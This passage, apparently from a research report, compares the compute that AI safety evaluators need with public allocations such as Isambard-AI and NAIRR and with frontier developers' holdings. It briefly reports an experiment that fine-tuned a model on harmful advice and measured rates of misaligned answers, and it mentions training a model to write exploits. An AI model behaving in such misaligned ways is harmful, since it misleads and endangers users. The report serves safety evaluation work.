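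The main experiments trained all 120 billion parameters of a model. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 1.9 TB of memory, or 24 H100s. Two of the training stages together used about 860 million tokens, which would take at most 860 H100-hours of arithmetic for each version of the model. The team needed several versions because it compared different sets of documents and then repeated the last stage of training with five sets of harmful advice.

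In broad tests outside the labelled context, 17% of answers were misaligned with the best-known version of the method, compared with 41% for a model that had seen the same label without the explanatory documents. A simpler method that changed only the prompt during training did at least as well overall. O'Brien and colleagues also tried models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, but the benefit did not reliably carry over to either.

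That last finding is a good reason to give safety researchers large allocations. A team with only enough compute for the 120-billion-parameter model could not have discovered how sensitive the method was to the model and training settings. Even the largest of the three models is only about half the size of Kimi K2.

All three projects trained models in order to study them, rather than auditing a model that a developer had just released. They still show that a public machine can handle the kinds of work evaluators need to do. They are weaker evidence of what compute an evaluator with no link to AISI could get, because a government institute can arrange access that the open calls don't offer.

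### Rules that make evaluation harder

#### Subject priorities

AI Open Access favours six areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not one of them. "AI for scientific discovery" includes new algorithms and software tools, so a team developing a new interpretability method might fit. A team measuring how well Kimi K3 writes exploits would find it harder to show that its work speeds up science.

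Evaluators can most easily get the smallest British allocation, which is offered through the Gateway route, and have the most trouble qualifying for the largest. Gateway's suggested topics include resistance to adversarial attacks and algorithms that can explain their decisions. Applicants still have to say how their work supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, but those include defence and digital technology.

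Only research organisations can apply to AI Open Access for fundamental research. Businesses and other non-academic groups have to apply under more commercial categories, and UKRI limits the share of their project costs that free compute can cover. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the limit is 70%. If UKRI valued GPU-hours at $2, an organisation receiving 50,000 of them would have to spend at least $43,000 of its own money on the project. An evaluator that employs engineers would probably spend that much anyway, but a maximum allocation would require it to spend $1.2 million.

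#### Short terms and slow starts

Evaluators often want to test a model soon after its release, but it can take nearly four months to get from a NAIRR proposal to a first job. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Kimi K3 within about three months, so a team that applied for GPUs to study K3 might not have received them until after K3.1 Pro came out.

Alam (2025), presenting slides from the Bristol team that runs Isambard-AI, warned that AI research can become outdated while researchers wait for an allocation, and set a target of days to weeks for that wait. The Gateway route comes fairly close, at about a month. AI Open Access took a little over five weeks from its deadline to the earliest start date, but a team that misses the deadline has to wait for another call, which may have different priorities.

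Gateway awards last three months. Users can't postpone their start date after the award and get extensions only in exceptional circumstances. In those three months they have to install software, fix errors and run the experiment. Getting a trillion-parameter model to train efficiently could take up much of that time. Researchers can apply as often as they like, but each application has to stand alone, so they can't simply split one large project into several Gateway awards.

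The partial lotteries add a different kind of uncertainty, because an evaluator who has promised results by a certain date can't rely on winning a draw. They are still a fair way to choose between equally good proposals, and they spare reviewers from making distinctions they can't justify.

#### Limits on large jobs and storage

AI Open Access puts quotas on each project's use over its lifetime, which could hinder full fine-tuning. If UKRI divided a 50,000-chip-hour allocation into six equal monthly quotas, a job on 200 chips would use up a month's quota in 42 hours. A team could avoid this by agreeing on an uneven schedule in advance, if UKRI allowed it.

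UKRI can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible. An independent group testing a newly released model could lose access just when its results would be most useful. A government evaluator's work is more likely to count as urgent.

Summit supplied most of the NAIRR pilot's capacity in 2024, but applicants had to propose work that needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. Few evaluators have ever had a job that large, so Summit was out of reach for most of them even before it closed.

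Storage is a particular problem for interpretability. Isambard-AI has about 26.5 PB, or under 7 TB for each of its 4,000 users if divided equally. That is too little to hold one full training checkpoint of Kimi K2 (10 TB) or the activations from a single layer (115 TB). Activations from all 61 layers would fill more than a quarter of the machine's storage. The University of Bristol is building a large new storage system next to the supercomputer, which should help. It is also preparing a service that runs AI models for users, so evaluators who only need to query a model may not have to load it themselves.

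#### Confidential and hazardous tests

NAIRR requires researchers to make the products of their work openly available. This is reasonable for most publicly funded projects, but taken literally it could cover confidential test questions, or a copy of an open model that evaluators have trained to write exploits. The rule may be more flexible in practice, because applicants can declare restrictions on their data, code and outputs in the proposal. Evaluators should settle what they can withhold before starting work.

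Applying for compute can reveal an evaluator's confidential test plans. NAIRR's matching committee includes representatives of AI developers as well as of the public machines, so a developer could learn how an evaluator plans to test its model. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposal from the private partners. AI Open Access has no private partners on a committee, but its applicants read each other's proposals, so evaluators should describe a confidential test in general terms.

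British security rules limit the most sensitive work. The government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* says that only the Official level applies to Isambard-AI, in Bristol. Official covers most government information, and one medical project already uses sensitive health service data on the machine. But a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may draw on Secret material, and the team would have to run that part on another system, even if it had GPU-hours left on Isambard-AI.

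## Which experiments fit which budgets

An evaluator with plenty of GPU-hours may still be unable to run a job. The model also has to fit in the memory of the GPUs available at one time, and the results have to fit on disk.

### Five budgets

| Budget | H100-hours | GPUs at once | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with eight H200s, one year | 70,000 | 8 | 30 TB (assumed) |
| One project on a campus cluster, one year | 4,300 | 32 (assumed) | 50 TB (assumed) |
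| 10,000-hour allocation on Isambard-AI, three months | 10,000 | Hundreds, for short periods | 220 TB |
| 1.4-million-hour allocation on Isambard-AI, one year | 1.4 million | Hundreds | 220 TB |
| All of Isambard-AI, one year | 48 million | 5,448 | 26.5 PB |

The lab is better equipped than most, since a typical academic can use about four GPUs. The campus project gets only one account's share of a cluster the size of Stanford's Marlowe, so the lab has 16 times as many GPU-hours, even though the whole cluster is 31 times the size of the lab's one node.

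The limit of 32 GPUs on campus is a guess, but shared centres set limits of this kind. The Ohio Supercomputer Center allows each job at most four of its nodes with four 80 GB GPUs, or 16 GPUs in total. Many institutions have much less GPU capacity than Stanford. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* reports that four institutions hold about 74% of Australia's institutional GPU capacity.

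The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI. BriCS's *Job scheduling* lists 1,320 four-GPU nodes in the main queue. It also lists a cap of 32 GPUs per project, which appears to apply only to the machine's small first phase. Jobs in the main queue can run for at most 24 hours, so longer ones have to save their state and restart. *Storage spaces* lists a quota of 200 TiB (220 TB) per project. That is far more than an equal share of the machine's storage, which about 120 projects would fill if they all used their full quota.

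### Needs against budgets

The next table compares one run of each worked example on Kimi K2 with these budgets. Each cell lists the tests the job fails, or says "fits" if it passes all three.

| Job | Hours; GPUs; storage | Eight-GPU lab | Campus project | 10,000 hours | 1.4 million hours | All of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8; 8; 1 TB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
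| Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA | 33; 8; 1 TB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all parameters | 400; 200; 12 TB | Memory | Memory | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 5,600; 8; 1 TB | Fits | Hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Dictionary, one layer | 1,700; 8; 115 TB | Storage | Storage | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Dictionaries, 61 layers | 62,000; 8; 7 PB | Storage | Hours, storage | Hours, storage | Storage | Fits |
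| Agent evaluation, 20 billion tokens | 1,830; 8; 1 TB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The hours for short jobs include time when the chips are reserved but not computing. Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about eight minutes of arithmetic on 200 GPUs, but the table allows two hours for loading the model and saving the result. The eight-GPU entries are for H200s, and a team with 80 GB chips would need about 16.

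The jobs fail in nine of the 35 cells. In six of those, the only shortfall is in memory or storage, so more hours wouldn't help. Storage limits are usually easier to work around than memory limits. The lab can't store 115 TB of activations, but it could stream them, because the 4-bit model (594 GB) and one dictionary in training (240 GB) both fit in the node's 1,128 GB of GPU memory. The job would take about nine days.

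#### Enough hours, too few GPUs

The campus project has ten times the GPU-hours it needs to fine-tune every parameter of Kimi K2, but it can use only 32 H100s at once, and the job needs 200. Running for longer on fewer chips doesn't help, because the job needs 16 TB of GPU memory throughout and 32 H100s have 2.6 TB. Moving the optimiser state to CPU memory would lower the minimum to about 64 H100s, still twice the project's limit.

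That method saves less on Isambard-AI because BriCS allocates only 115 GB of ordinary memory with each GPU, while an eight-GPU node with 2 TB has about 250 GB per GPU. If each GPU's own memory is counted as 80 GB, the team would need at least 84 GPUs before storing any activations.

An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours covers the run on 200 GPUs but leaves little room for mistakes, because two days of debugging on that many GPUs would use 9,600 GPU-hours.

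#### Enough hours, too little storage

Training dictionaries for all 61 layers would use about 4% of a 1.4-million-hour allocation, but the activations would take up 32 times the project's storage quota.

The team could instead record one layer, train its dictionary, delete the activations and move to the next. Running the model again for each layer brings the total to about 83,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the allocation. On 64 GPUs, each layer would take just under a day and the whole job about two months. The finished dictionaries take up only 1.8 TB, but the team has to copy them elsewhere before the project ends, because BriCS then deletes any remaining data.

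#### One run, but not a project

The reinforcement learning run uses 56% of a 10,000 GPU-hour allocation. On 16 GPUs it would take 15 days, and the 24-hour job limit would split it into at least 15 jobs.

BriCS expects projects to spread their use evenly, and its *Resource Management Model* describes using a year's allocation in one month as unfair to others. Spread evenly over three months, 10,000 GPU-hours would keep about five GPUs running, which is too few to hold Kimi K2. Any project with that allocation therefore has to run Kimi K2 in bursts, and BriCS doesn't say how uneven the use can be. The rule is a bigger problem for a team that wants to spend 1.4 million GPU-hours in the month after a model's release, which would take about 1,900 GPUs running continuously.

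The single run also leaves only 4,400 hours for everything else. If trial runs and failures double the total to 11,200 hours, the project fits only if UKRI grants the one extension it allows, to 15,000 hours.

### Trial runs and slower chips

The table counts each run twice to allow for trial and failed runs. It shows results at the standard utilisation of 20% of peak speed, and at 10% and 40%. These figures assume that text generation speed changes in proportion to utilisation.

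| Job | One run, 20% | Project, 20% | Project, 10% | Project, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA | 33 | 66 | 132 | 33 |
| Dictionary, one layer | 1,700 | 3,400 | 6,800 | 1,700 |
| Agent evaluation | 1,830 | 3,660 | 7,320 | 1,830 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 5,600 | 11,200 | 22,400 | 5,600 |
| Two reinforcement learning recipes, three seeds each, with tests | 36,800 | 74,000 | 147,000 | 37,000 |
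| Dictionaries, 61 layers | 62,000 | 124,000 | 248,000 | 62,000 |

At the standard rate, adding the allowance for trial runs changes only one result, as reinforcement learning no longer fits into 10,000 hours. At 10% utilisation, the agent evaluation also becomes too large for the campus project. At 40%, the compute saved by higher utilisation offsets the allowance, so the reinforcement learning project fits into 10,000 hours again. The comparison of two recipes is slightly too large for the eight-GPU lab at 20% utilisation, but takes the lab about six months at 40%.

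The two largest budgets cover all of these hours even at 10%. Utilisation has no effect on the memory and storage failures.

Reinforcement learning could fall outside this range. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which puts the standard 20% towards the low end. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The example here averages about 13% because it already assumes slow writing. One run would take about 15,000 hours at 5% utilisation and about 74,000 at 1%. LMSYS's short run on Kimi K3 reached only roughly 0.2%.

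### Developers' compute

Even a full year of Isambard-AI is small compared with the compute developers have. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. Its latest figures put the largest, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, about 270 times that of Isambard-AI. At full speed, Colossus 2 could supply Isambard-AI's yearly total in 32 hours, the 1.4-million-hour allocation in just under an hour and the 10,000-hour allocation in 24 seconds.

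These comparisons are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and one site may run many jobs for different users. Epoch AI also defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit speed, while the examples here use 16-bit arithmetic. Errors of this size don't change the conclusion when the ratio is in the hundreds.

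A developer can also use several sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That is about 17 times its total two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and that half could supply the 74,000-hour project in about five minutes.

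The gap between public and frontier computing is growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, doubling about every nine months (2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023). Britain has promised to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030, which means doubling every 14 months if the expansion counts from 2025. At current rates, British researchers would fall further behind even if the government keeps its promise.

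#### A whole programme or a single check

The gap matters most to a group that wants to repeat a developer's whole research programme. The training run that produces a released model is only a small part of what the developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their finances before going public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

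These shares imply that total spending was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs, much larger than the multiplier of 2 used above. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the multiplier in FLOPs is probably lower.

At $2 per H100-hour, the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would have bought 2.5 billion hours, or 52 years of Isambard-AI. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, which would buy about a year and a half of Isambard-AI at the same price. A group that learned from published results could skip many of the failed experiments, but no public programme offers an allocation close to either amount.

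The compute needed for a single check increases with the model's size and the amount of text, but doesn't depend on how many chips the developer owns. A probe on Kimi K2 would still take one node for an hour if Moonshot bought a million more GPUs. However, developers with more compute may release new versions more often, which would give evaluators more models to test.

Small budgets can support original research too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. However, the list includes only ideas that worked, so it leaves out the compute used on ideas that failed. Among the improvements that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year.

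### Is compute the main obstacle?

The most direct evidence on this is a survey that CSET ran in 2022, mostly in June, described in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The contact list had about 31,000 people. Most had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences while at an American institution, and 3,894 worked in AI roles in industry. Under 2% of the list responded, with 410 people completing the survey and 123 completing part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities and 29% in industry.

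Respondents considered skilled people more important than compute. In their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would spend the extra money first on hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would spend it first on compute.

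They also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, in the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Academics reported about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project, though the survey didn't adjust for the type of GPU. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

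#### Why the survey may not apply to evaluators

The survey is more than four years old and predates both ChatGPT and, by three years, Moonshot's release of Kimi K2. Few respondents could have been trying to fine-tune or interpret a trillion-parameter open model, because none of this kind existed. Only 143 said they worked on natural language processing. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute limits progress on very large general-purpose models, but say this affects a small minority of AI researchers. Evaluators who want to study the largest models belong to that minority.

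Researchers also choose projects to suit the compute they have. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately picked work that didn't need it, saying "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas." A researcher who never considers an experiment on 200 GPUs won't reject it for lack of compute, so the survey would not record the shortage. The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about not having enough, and heavy users in universities worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may choose compute-heavy fields or methods first and then run into the limits.

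This objection is weaker for evaluators than for academics in general. An evaluator who has to test Kimi K3 can't choose another topic, as an academic could, or answer the same question with a small model.

A later study of published papers has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of language-processing papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of the GPU power reported each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of citations. Papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Good research doesn't require a large cluster, but the study covers only experiments that researchers managed to run and publish, and citations don't measure whether anyone could have tested a particular model.

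Compute is a real obstacle for evaluators who want to do full fine-tuning, run reinforcement learning repeatedly or train dictionaries for every layer. A single well-equipped node can handle probes, LoRA and most agent evaluations, so compute is a much smaller obstacle for that work. Evaluators doing it are more likely to lack engineers, good training examples or, for closed models, permission.

Teams can also mistake a shortage of engineers for a shortage of compute. Workshop Labs trained Kimi K2 Thinking 53 times faster after changing its software, a bigger gain than a team would get by going from one node to 50. But when CSET asked which resources the government should provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Grants, which teams can spend on either, were the most popular choice, with 325.
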